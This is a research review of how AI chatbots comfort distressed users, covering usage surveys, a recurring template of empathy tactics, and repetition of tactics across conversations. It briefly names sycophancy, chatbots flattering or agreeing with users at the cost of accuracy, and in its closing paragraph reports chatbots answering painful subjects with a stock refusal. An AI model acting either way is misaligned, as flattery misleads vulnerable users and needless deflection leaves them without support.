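# Stock phrases of comfort in AI chatbots and their effects on the people who rely on them

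## How people use chatbots for comfort, and what "the same language" can mean

Companies sell AI chatbots mostly as tools for finding information, writing and coding, but many people also tell them about break-ups, panic, grief and bad days at work. The replies tend to sound alike, even when the chatbots come from competing companies. A chatbot will usually say that it is sorry, restate the problem, tell the user that the feeling makes sense and offer some advice. Researchers have begun to measure how alike the replies are and to study how this kind of comfort affects people who keep coming back for it.

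*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical example. A Reddit user had described getting so angry over a video game that it led to self-harm, and had recognised that this was becoming bad for their health. The model's reply begins "I'm really sorry to hear that" and restates the problem. It then says it is understandable to feel passionate about something one enjoys, expresses concern about the self-harm, and praises the user for noticing the problem, calling this "an important first step". Six numbered suggestions follow: time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, kinder self-talk, talking to someone trusted, and professional help. The reply ends by telling the user that their well-being matters more than any game.

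All of this is supportive language, wording meant to comfort someone in distress. Each part is an empathy tactic, a single identifiable supportive move in a text. Gueorguieva and colleagues distinguish ten of them. In their terms, the reply opens with an emotional expression ("I'm really sorry"), moves to paraphrasing and validation, and then continues with advice and some related information, such as the remark that regular breaks stop frustration from building up.

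### Three types of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built for many tasks, and people also use them for comfort. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for an ongoing personal relationship. They typically have a name and a backstory, and their makers tune them for warmth, affirmation and continuity between sessions, according to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026).

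Therapeutic chatbots differ from both because they are designed to deliver a structured mental-health programme, which researchers then test in trials. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes Vivibot, which took young adult cancer survivors through exercises in goal-setting, kindness, mindfulness and seeing situations more positively. By the fourth week, its users reported a larger drop in anxiety than a group that received no treatment.

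Results like that one are weak evidence about someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce at two in the morning, because nobody chose exercises for that conversation in advance and it may include none. Li and colleagues sort their evidence by type of chatbot for this reason. They find the clearest support for therapeutic chatbots relieving symptoms in the short term, while the evidence that companion chatbots lastingly reduce loneliness is still emerging. In an experiment with 2,936 Americans, structured chatbot dialogues on themes such as gratitude and meaning improved mood and life satisfaction in the short term, but Vannoy and colleagues warn that these gains may not carry over to informal, unstructured use.

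### How many people do this

Published figures for how many people use chatbots for comfort range from 4% to 72%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions asked. Two good recent surveys cover American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, and the health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 at about the same time. British figures come from a survey of 2,028 people in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026).

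Three surveys cover young Americans. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers that autumn. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children.

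| Survey | Whom the percentage describes | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| KFF | US adults | Sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| KFF | US adults | Talked through personal mental health concerns with AI, as with a companion | 9% |
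| AISI | UK survey participants | Used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use chatbots at least weekly | Use them for personal and emotional support | 31% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teens, 13 to 17 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | US teens, 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% (52% at least a few times a month) |
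| Robb and Mann | US teens, 13 to 17 | Use AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US children, 9 to 17, who use AI | Ever use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% (5% daily) |
| Common Sense Media | All US children, 9 to 17 | Would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first | 5% |

The 72% figure is the most likely to mislead, because the definition of "AI companions" that the teenagers read before answering was broad. It included chatting about one's day or interests, and it counted ChatGPT or Claude when someone used them as companions. A boy who had once talked about football with ChatGPT could reasonably have said yes. When Robb and Mann asked about emotional or mental health support, the share fell to 12%, and McClain and colleagues found the same share a few months later with a different question. Still, a third of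 the teenagers who had tried a companion had at some point discussed something important with it instead of with a person, though only 4% did so frequently.

The two American surveys of adults also roughly agree. KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up symptoms or compared treatments, and its narrower figure of 9% is close to Pew's 10%. So a fair estimate is that about one in ten American adults talk to a chatbot about their troubles at all. The share is higher among adults under 30, at one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, a chart from the same February survey.

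The higher British numbers come from different measures. AISI's category includes companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support. Enock and Margetts count only regular users, and they gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example of personal and emotional support. The 37% among children is also a share of AI users, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed, and a child can tell a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend without thinking of it as emotional support. The Rithm Project's wording was "personal and relational support", and Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) gives its result as 18% of American teenagers.

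None of these surveys measures reliance directly. The closest figures are the 4% of British participants who use AI for emotional purposes every day and the 5% of American children who would go to a chatbot before any person. The groups and questions differ, but both figures suggest roughly one person in twenty, far below the "ever used" figures.

Most of this comfort probably comes from general-purpose products. In Pew's February survey 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.ai, so even if every Character.ai user went there for emotional support, they would make up less than a third of the 10%. (Pew didn't ask about Replika or other companion chatbots, which would add a little.)

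### Four kinds of sameness

Someone who complains that chatbots all sound the same could mean at least four things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

In the simplest sense, "the same language" means repeated wording. A phrase such as "I'm really sorry to hear that" appears in reply after reply, and anyone with a set of transcripts can count how often.

Replies can also repeat the same order of moves in different words. Suppose a student writes that she has failed an exam, and a chatbot answers that failing after months of work must hurt, that most people would feel crushed, and that she could ask her tutor about a resit. This reply shares hardly a phrase with the one about the video game, yet both restate, then validate, then advise. A template is an order of empathy tactics that recurs across many replies.

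A reply can therefore follow a standard form and still be specific to the user. The gaming reply mentions the game, the rage and the self-harm, and suggests limits on gaming sessions, so it would make no sense to the student. Doctors also take a history, examine, explain and prescribe in much the same order with every patient, and few patients conclude from this that the doctor wasn't listening. Finding a template doesn't by itself show that the chatbot missed what the user said, or that the user felt dismissed.

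A third meaning of "the same language" is repetition within a conversation, as when a user sends ten messages in an evening and receives validation ten times. The measure for this is tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one reply appears again in the next. Researchers can't calculate it from a sample of single replies, however large.

"The same language" can also mean homogeneity across models, which is similarity among the replies that different models give to the same request. This differs from homogeneity within a model, which is similarity among one model's replies when the same request is repeated. A model could give very predictable replies that sound nothing like those of other models.

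All of these need a baseline, the level of similarity to expect without the effect in question, because people comforting each other also say "I'm so sorry" often. The usual baseline is a set of human replies to the same post. The choice of humans matters, since the hired writers with a psychology background in one of Gueorguieva and colleagues' studies used quite a different mix of tactics from the Reddit commenters in the other.

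The four kinds also differ in who could notice them. Someone who writes to a chatbot once can't know that thousands of strangers received the same template, so the repetition is unlikely to damage that person's trust. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every night will notice the repetition. Similarity between models matters most to a person who gets tired of one chatbot, switches to another, and finds that it sounds the same.

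### What the studies measure

Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader judges a message to be, whatever its author feels. This definition leaves open whether a machine can empathise, which is useful because psychologists disagree about what empathy is even in humans. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Empathy can mean understanding someone's view, sharing their emotion, or caring about their welfare. It also matters who is judging. In many experiments the reader is a paid rater with no stake in the problem, and a rater who sees one reply is in a different position from a distressed person reading their fiftieth.

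In most surveys, trust means believing that the information is right. Enock and Margetts asked about accuracy and found that 63% to 70% of respondents trust chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and legal matters, compared with 38% on personal relationships. Robb and Mann asked teenagers how much they trust an AI companion's "information or advice"; half trusted it little or not at all. Users can also trust or doubt that a comforting sentence was a response to them in particular and not a stock phrase. Repeated wording seems most likely to affect this second kind of trust, which the survey questions do not measure.

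Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants, which is not the same as being alone. Wellbeing is a broader term, which Vannoy and colleagues use to cover good mood, satisfaction with life, and lower loneliness, anxiety, depression and stress. Because it covers so much, a finding that a chatbot "improves wellbeing" may mean only that people felt better ten minutes later. The measures can also be very short. For example, Common Sense Media asked children to rate their happiness from zero to ten.

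People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort and either become distressed when it is unavailable or find it hard to cut down. Researchers disagree about whether "dependence" is the right word. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how well each of several statements about these experiences fits them, and researchers add up the ratings. Many of the ideas come from older work on phones and the internet. For example, Common Sense Media's earlier research on children covered whether they found it hard to stop using technology once they had started, used it to escape bad feelings, or became restless or irritable without it.

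For AI, Common Sense Media used a single question, which asked how hard it would be to go a month without it. Of the children who use AI, 20% said it would be somewhat or very hard, and among daily users 42% did. This is a weak measure of emotional dependence because "AI" in that survey included homework helpers and search summaries, so a child who would find the month hard may be thinking of schoolwork. Some 16% of the children who use AI for homework said they have difficulty starting or finishing it without the help.

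### Three possible causes

If a study finds that people who confide in chatbots grow more attached to them, or lonelier, repeated wording is one possible cause. Familiar phrases might become a soothing ritual, or users might tire of them and feel unheard. Warmth is another possible cause. Validation and reassurance could draw people in even if the wording were always new, and could do harm where warmth becomes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' interests. A third is the amount of use, since time spent with any chatbot, even a curt one, leaves less time for friends and sleep.

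An experiment could separate the effects of wording, warmth and time. To test wording, researchers would vary only the phrasing and order of the replies, keeping warmth and time the same. To test warmth, they would compare a kind chatbot with a neutral one over equal time. In ordinary use the three are hard to separate, because a person who talks to a warm chatbot every day gets more warmth, more repetition and more hours of conversation.

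Surveys also leave the direction of cause unclear. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. The organisation cautions that lonely children may be more likely to turn to AI, or that something else may cause both. It collected no data on the wording of the replies, so the gap can't be attributed to stock phrases.

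## The shared template in single replies

The best evidence that chatbots comfort people in a set form comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 replies from people. They labeled the function of each phrase and looked for a recurring order. One order fits most of the model replies and far fewer of the human ones. But this order is looser than it first appears, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which people the models are compared with.

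### Ten tactics and two studies

Gueorguieva and colleagues wanted a list of tactics that a reader can point to in a text. "Active listening" was too vague, so they included two things active listeners tend to do, asking questions and restating what they have heard. Three raters revised the list as they read replies and settled on ten tactics.

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Example |
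| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Treats the feeling as normal or reasonable | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | Offers a fact, an explanation or a resource | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
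| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength, worth or ability | "You've got this" |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | "It wasn't your fault" |
| Self-disclosure | none | Shares a similar experience | "That happened to me too" |
| Assistance | none | Offers to help personally | "I'm here for you" |
| Questioning | none | Asks about the person or the problem | "How are you feeling?" |

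The letters are shorthand for writing down the order of tactics in a reply. The last three tactics have no letter here because they play no part in the template. The raters also found thanks, prayers and endearments like "babe" in the human replies, but dropped them from the list because they were rare.

For the first study, the team used 101 Reddit posts about romantic relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered every post, with instructions to act as a peer supporter and write an appropriate and empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. For comparison, 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote a total of 290 replies, as if to a close friend and at any length they liked.

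The second study used 1,000 new posts and later versions of the same models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. GPT-4o answered only 962 posts, because Microsoft's content policy blocked the rest. For the human replies, the team took the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post, instead of having people write replies for the study.

In the first study, people marked the tactics in each reply phrase by phrase. Three raters marked the same 100 replies, and one of them then marked the rest. On the shared replies, the three agreed fairly well on which tactics were present, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less well on the order. Turning one rater's sequence of tactics into another's took 3.7 changes on average, and the sequences were only about 11 tactics long.

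The second study had too many replies for people to mark, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked them. On the replies that people had already marked, it averaged 0.70 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tactics and false alarms. It was good at spotting advice (0.84) and self-disclosure (0.83) but much worse at spotting validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45).

### One reply, worked through

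Once someone has labeled each phrase with a letter for its tactic, a reply can be written as a string of letters. Several pieces of advice in a row count as a single A. One sentence can contain more than one tactic. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing, so the sentence is written as VP.

To describe orders that recur, Gueorguieva and colleagues borrowed regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. It needs only four symbols here:

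- Square brackets stand for any one of the letters inside them.
- A plus sign means "one or more times", so `[PV]+` fits P, V, PV, VPVP and so on.
- A question mark means "once or not at all".
- The caret, `^`, marks the start of the reply.

The opening of the template is `^X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`. A reply fits if it begins with an optional "I'm sorry", goes on to any mixture of paraphrasing and validation, perhaps adds one emotional expression or a word of encouragement, and then moves to any mixture of advice, information and paraphrasing. The full pattern adds two more rounds of comfort and advice:

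`^X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

The reply to the angry gamer, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, fits like this:

| Phrase or content | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | Emotional expression | `X?` |
| The user feels intense rage while playing | Paraphrasing | `[PV]+` |
| "It's understandable to" | Validation | `[PV]+` |
| "feel passionate about something you enjoy" | Paraphrasing | `[PV]+` |
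| "but it's concerning that" | Emotional expression | `[XE]?` |
| The anger is leading to self-harm | Paraphrasing | `[AIP]+` |
| Praise for noticing the problem, then "It's great that" | Empowerment and validation | `[VXER]+` |
| "you enjoy the game" | Paraphrasing | `[AIP]+` |
| Time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity and self-talk, with explanations for the first three | Advice and information, alternating | `[AIP]+` |
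| It's only a game, and everyone has bad luck | Reappraisal | `[VXER]+` |
| Talk to someone trusted, or see a therapist, and why | Advice and information, alternating | `[AIP]+` |
| Closing lines about well-being and not being alone | Five more tactics | Beyond the end |

The string is 26 letters long, and the pattern covers the first 21, or 80.8%. The opening alone would cover only six.

### How many replies fit

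The two things to measure are how many replies fit the pattern and how much of each fitting reply it covers. A short pattern fits more replies but covers less of each. The full-pattern figures below also count replies that follow the pattern but end before completing it.

| Writer | Fits the opening | Fits the full pattern | Share of a fitting reply that the full pattern covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
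| **First study** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Freelancers | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |

The models used a few tactics in almost every reply. In the first study, paraphrasing appeared in at least 97% of each model's replies and validation in at least 90%. In the second, both stayed near those levels, but advice fell to about 55% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Claude was good at identifying advice, so the drop is more likely due to the newer models or the different posts than to the change of annotator.

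Other tactics were rare. None of the models in the first study disclosed a personal experience, while 17% of the freelancers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did. Questions and offers of personal help were also scarce, appearing in roughly a tenth or fewer of each model's replies. The lack of personal stories may well be deliberate, because nobody would want a chatbot to invent them. That wouldn't explain why questions were scarce, since a model can ask one without pretending anything.

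### What a fit requires

The template's notation allows much more than its description in words suggests: restate and validate, advise, encourage, advise again. P is in both `[PV]` and `[AIP]`, so a reply that begins "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" fits the opening by the end of its first sentence and never has to give advice. In the second study, 83% of Llama 3.3's replies fit the full pattern but only 55% contain advice, so more than a quarter of its replies fit without containing any advice.

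The pattern is even looser after the opening. The seven tactics can come in any order, because `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` together contain all seven letters and a reply that stops early still counts. Only a personal story, a question or an offer of help can break the pattern, and only if it comes before the pattern ends. This is why the models' figures fall so little between the first two columns of the table.

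The models usually open by restating and validating, and after that they keep to seven of the ten tactics. They may also alternate steadily between advice and encouragement, as the gaming reply does, but the match rates can't show whether they do.

This also means that the human figures depend a good deal on self-disclosure, which is common on Reddit and which the pattern excludes, but self-disclosure can't fully explain them. About 32% of the Reddit comments contain no self-disclosure and only 6% fit the pattern, so at least a quarter of all the comments don't fit it for some other reason. Many of them don't start by restating the problem.

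An advantage of the looseness is that marking mistakes affect the result less. If a rater confuses paraphrasing with validation near the start of a reply, the reply will usually still fit the template, though confusing validation with advice there could change whether it fits.

### The human baseline

Gueorguieva and colleagues derived the pattern from the model replies. They noticed how the replies tended to begin, then searched the first study's data by computer for extensions that fitted many replies and covered much of each. The second study is a reasonable check against overfitting, because it used new posts and new model versions. But the team reports no matching search for the pattern that best fits Reddit comments. A template built around "that happened to me too" might fit those comments quite well.

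The comparison is also uneven because each model is a single author answering every post, while the human replies come from many people with different habits. One person who answered a hundred posts might also fall into a routine. The freelancers each wrote ten or more replies, enough for a first look at whether this happens, but the match rates are not broken down by writer.

The two groups of people also differ sharply. The freelancers paraphrased in 91% of replies and advised in 89%, and their ranking of tactics by frequency was almost the same as the models' (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Its correlation with the Reddit commenters' ranking was only 0.37. People with psychology training who are trying to be empathic apparently write replies fairly close to a model's. The team couldn't rule out that some of the freelancers used a chatbot, in which case the true human figure would be lower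 than 40%.

The freelancers are the fairer comparison because they and the models were both told to be empathic, whereas a Reddit commenter may just want to tell a story. The models' replies are about twice as likely as the freelancers' to fit the template. The second study's ratio of ten to one or more reflects how Reddit commenters write as much as how chatbots do.

### Newer models and other instructions

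Qwen3, the newest Qwen model, fits the template least well. Nearly all of its misses happen at the opening, where 38% of its replies fail to match. It paraphrases and validates in about 95% of its replies, but often starts in some other way. Qwen2.5 had fit best of all six models, so one new version changed the result considerably, and the template may not describe the models of late 2026.

Nobody appears to have tested a model released in 2026 for the pattern itself. The two closest studies count supportive moves but don't record their order. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) sent 54 invented messages about everyday troubles to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026. They gave the models no role to play and no target length. Two coders with clinical training sorted the contents of the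 162 replies by function.

Validation or acknowledgement appeared in 89.5% of the replies, and suggestions for handling the emotion in 84.6%. Two-thirds explained the user's feelings, for instance by saying why an emotion had arisen. About half gave practical suggestions, such as drafting an email. These results closely match the older models' habits, which suggests that the instruction to be a "peer supporter" didn't create them. The word limit probably didn't either, since four of the six models in the template studies averaged more than 150 words anyway.

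The newer models depart from the template finding in how often they ask questions. Notsu and colleagues found questions or other invitations to reflect in 35% of all replies, including about two-thirds of Claude's and fewer than a tenth of Gemini's. Their category is broader than Gueorguieva and colleagues' "questioning", so the increase in questions may be smaller than it looks. Still, a reply that asks a question early breaks the template, and Claude may do that often.

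The evidence from these 162 replies is limited. The three models that wrote the replies also invented the messages, which may be tidier than what a distressed person types. The coders settled their categories by discussion and never calculated how well they agreed. The study also included no human replies to the same messages, so it can't show whether the models' replies are more alike than people's.

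Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, used real posts instead. They had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then checked the replies for nine kinds of move. The three soothing moves (validating the feeling, calming the person down and affirming their worth) each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. Offering a new perspective and explaining the reaction each appeared in 68% to 85%.

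Instructions to act as a therapist or a friend made the replies more soothing than the default, by about a third to a half of a standard deviation. The therapist role also increased reframing, while the friend role slightly reduced it. A template that records only which tactics appear, and not how strongly, could miss these shifts entirely. Chi and colleagues had no human replies for comparison.

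Scholich et al. (2025) compared chatbots with human therapists. They found that the chatbots offered validation and reassurance, but gave too much directive advice and asked too few questions. According to Notsu and colleagues, the chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists and asked half as many questions that invited the person to say more. Chatbots have therefore asked fewer questions than both therapists and strangers on Reddit, though Claude's results suggest that this isn't a fixed property of language models.

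### The wording itself

Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) made the largest comparison of wording in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 24,114 posts from 55 mental-health forums on Reddit, with nothing added, and compared its answers with 138,758 human replies.

To measure variety, they turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the central point of all the replies, and calculated each reply's distance from it. The average distance was 57% smaller for the model than for people. Length may explain some of this difference, because the model wrote longer replies, and longer texts mix more words and so tend to look more average. The comparison was also between one model and many people, as in the template studies.

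Saha and colleagues also read the replies to 50 of the posts. The model usually followed the template's opening, acknowledging the difficulty first and then offering information and support, often as bullet points. It repeated stock suggestions across posts, such as seeing a therapist or joining a support group. The people who replied asked follow-up questions and told their own stories. Consistent with this, the model used "I" and similar words 70% less than people did, and "we" and similar words 71% less.

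Yet the model's replies were about 21% closer in meaning to the posts they answered than the human replies were. Replies that stayed on topic could still be inaccurate. When one person wrote about digging ingrown hairs out of their legs, the model began by congratulating them on getting their face-picking under control.

The lack of self-disclosure looks less absolute in casual conversation. Oliver (2026), in *That Breaks My Heart*, typed identical messages into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude in October 2025. In reply to a message about a tongue burnt on hot coffee, ChatGPT and Claude began with "Ugh", Gemini with "Oh no" and Copilot with "Oof". Copilot later wrote that it could "feel the frustration" of a ruined document, and Gemini once replied "I know how that feels". Gemini's remark comes very close to "I've felt the same way", which Gueorguieva and colleagues' coding guide counts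 as self-disclosure. Oliver held twelve conversations with each chatbot and gave no counts, so the study shows that such phrases occur but not how often.

Other comparisons find that models are uniform in how much empathy they express. *One Question, Four Voices* (2026) compared replies to people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and found that the AI replies clustered near the top of the emotional-support scales. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) collected 3,652 replies to people who had received abusive messages online. The replies came from four models, lay people and mental health professionals, and GPT-4o rated each one from 1 to 7. On validation, the models averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while both human groups averaged about 2.5 with a standard deviation of nearly 1.5. The amount of validation someone receives is therefore more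 predictable from a model than from another person.

The models' advice, by contrast, was more varied than that of the lay people. The models suggested 5.6 ways of coping per reply, against 1.3 for people, ranging from reporting the harasser to answering with humour. Three-quarters of what the lay people suggested was some form of avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the sender. Bergner and colleagues don't show whether a model gives the same five or six suggestions every time, but a person who asked several friends the same question would probably hear from more than one of them that they should block the sender.

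## Repetition over the course of a conversation

In a long conversation, the quality of any one reply matters less than whether the replies change as the person says more. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* by tracking the ten empathy tactics from each reply to the next. Chatbots reused tactics about twice as often as people did. Most of that difference may come from chatbots writing longer replies.

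### Calculating tactic stickiness

Tactic stickiness is the probability that a tactic T appears in a reply given that it appeared in the previous one, written P(T in reply *t* | T in reply *t* − 1).

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that a friend has cancelled on her again. The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry. It makes sense that you're hurt after she cancelled again. You could tell her how it felt." The user tries this, and the friend laughs at her. The chatbot then replies, "That sounds humiliating, and anyone would be upset. Maybe give it a few days before you talk. What did you say when she laughed?"

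| Tactic | First reply | Second reply | Reappears? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry" | | No |
| Validation | "It makes sense" | "anyone would be upset" | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | "you're hurt after she cancelled again" | "That sounds humiliating" | Yes |
| Advice | "You could tell her how it felt" | "Maybe give it a few days" | Yes |
| Questioning | | "What did you say when she laughed?" | Not counted |

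Three of the first reply's four tactics reappear in the second, so stickiness for this pair is 0.75. The question in the second reply doesn't count because the first reply didn't contain one. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since the user was hurt twice and validating her feelings both times seems reasonable.

### Chatbots and people compared

Zhan and colleagues analysed 322 real conversations in which users sought emotional support from chatbots. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from a study of office workers described below. For human replies, they used 50 conversations from the Lend-an-Ear benchmark. They marked the tactics in every reply using a language model they had trained on hand-labeled sentences.

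| Who wrote the replies | Pairs of consecutive replies | Overlap in two-word phrases | BERTScore | Tactic stickiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

All three models date from 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied three-quarters of the chatbot pairs. The results therefore describe old chatbots, though they are very similar across the three models.

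BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, shows no extra repetition by the models. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, matches it with the closest word in the other text, and averages how close the matches are. One likely reason for the result is that consecutive replies in a conversation are about the same subject, whoever writes them. Another is that BERTScore measures what a text means, not what it does for the reader. For example, "You could tell her how it felt" and "Did you tell her how it felt?" are close in meaning, although the first is advice and the second is a question.

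The models reused two-word phrases four to five times as often as people did, a larger ratio than the one for stickiness. But measuring overlap in wording doesn't detect tactics repeated in new words. The two invented replies above share no two-word phrases, even though their stickiness is 0.75.

### How much of the gap is length

Long replies have room for more of the ten tactics, so they should score higher on repetition even if the writer has no tendency to repeat anything. If a reply contains *k* of the ten tactics, picked at random, each tactic in the previous reply has a *k* in 10 chance of reappearing. A reply that contained all ten would repeat every tactic in the reply before it.

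Zhan and colleagues report the number of tactics per reply for the human supporters and for two small newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but not for the three older ones. The table compares the stickiness they measured with the level expected by chance, calculated as above. The last row shows a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to score well on counselling quality.

| Who wrote the replies | Words per reply | Tactics per reply | Stickiness expected by chance | Stickiness measured |
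| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained for quality | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The values in the first two Qwen3 rows are 0.24 and 0.30 above the human figure, and chance alone would produce gaps of 0.25 and 0.27. So the number of tactics per reply accounts for nearly all of the difference between these models and people.

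The Qwen3 figures are also odd. The models wrote each reply as a continuation of a conversation between people, and the paper's worked examples compare the model's reply with the *human* reply before it. If the averages are calculated the same way, Qwen3 scored above 0.5 for stickiness with no earlier replies of its own to repeat.

The same explanation probably accounts for much of the older models' result. Advice appeared in 64% to 89% of the chatbots' replies and information in 63% to 80%. If a model gives advice at random in 80% of its replies, advice will follow advice 80% of the time. The older models' replies were probably also very long. In the office workers' study, which used versions of the same three models, replies averaged about 1,370 characters, or well over 200 words. The human supporters' replies averaged 21 words.

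Length can't easily explain one of Zhan and colleagues' findings. They also calculated how often a tactic appears when the previous reply did *not* contain it, which would equal the stickiness if only chance were at work. The two rates were fairly close for people but far apart for the chatbots.

That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because conversations differ. For example, half of users might want practical help and get advice in 90% of replies, while the other half want to vent and get it in 40%. A reply with advice would then be followed by more advice about 75% of the time, and a reply without advice would be followed by advice only 47% of the time, even if one reply had no effect on the next. Some of the gap that Zhan and colleagues found could therefore reflect differences between users.

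Still, reply length doesn't fully determine stickiness. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B which tactics the earlier replies had used and asked for different ones, its stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.40, even though its replies stayed about as long and contained almost as many tactics.

A user who gets advice in nine replies out of ten still experiences repetition, whatever the cause. But the evidence fits a model that uses half of its tactics in every reply at least as well as it fits one that gets stuck on a single tactic.

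The human baseline also has problems. Two of the three Lend-an-Ear conversations printed in the paper open with the same sentence, which suggests that the troubles were scripted. The human supporters' replies were varied but not especially good. An automated judge scored their empathy at 2.90 out of 5, compared with 3.60 and 3.75 for the two untrained Qwen3 models. When one person felt overwhelmed, the supporter replied, "Wow, I could have typed exactly the same thing!" and began to explain what had helped in their own case. The person replied that they were just looking for someone to understand.

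### Whether users mind

The only direct test of whether stickiness puts users off uses conversations that Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected for *SENSE-7*. They randomly assigned employees of a large technology company to one of four chatbots and asked each employee to have at least five conversations over about four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had succeeded in their task, been engaged, had a positive interaction, and would use the chatbot again for the same task.

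Zhan and colleagues found that, in the 69 conversations where people had sought emotional support, higher stickiness was associated with less willingness to use the chatbot again (rank correlation −0.287, p = 0.017). This was the only significant result among their eight tests, which compared both stickiness and the number of new tactics per reply with each of the four ratings.

If repetition made no difference and the eight tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up about 13% of the time. A standard correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The other three correlations with stickiness were also negative, between −0.155 and −0.177, but this adds little evidence because people who like a conversation tend to rate it well on everything. The correlation with willingness to return is also weak, since stickiness accounts for only about 8%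 of the variation in how the conversations rank on it.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that repetition was the cause. One of the four chatbots was GPT-4 with extra instructions to be empathic, and participants rated it as more empathic than the others. If it also varied its tactics more, the correlation could reflect which chatbot people got. Refusals could also produce a correlation. Some participants who raised painful subjects got a stock answer that began "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" and then said that the chatbot couldn't help. A chatbot that gave this answer twice would score as very sticky, but the refusal would be a better reason for users to leave than the repetition.

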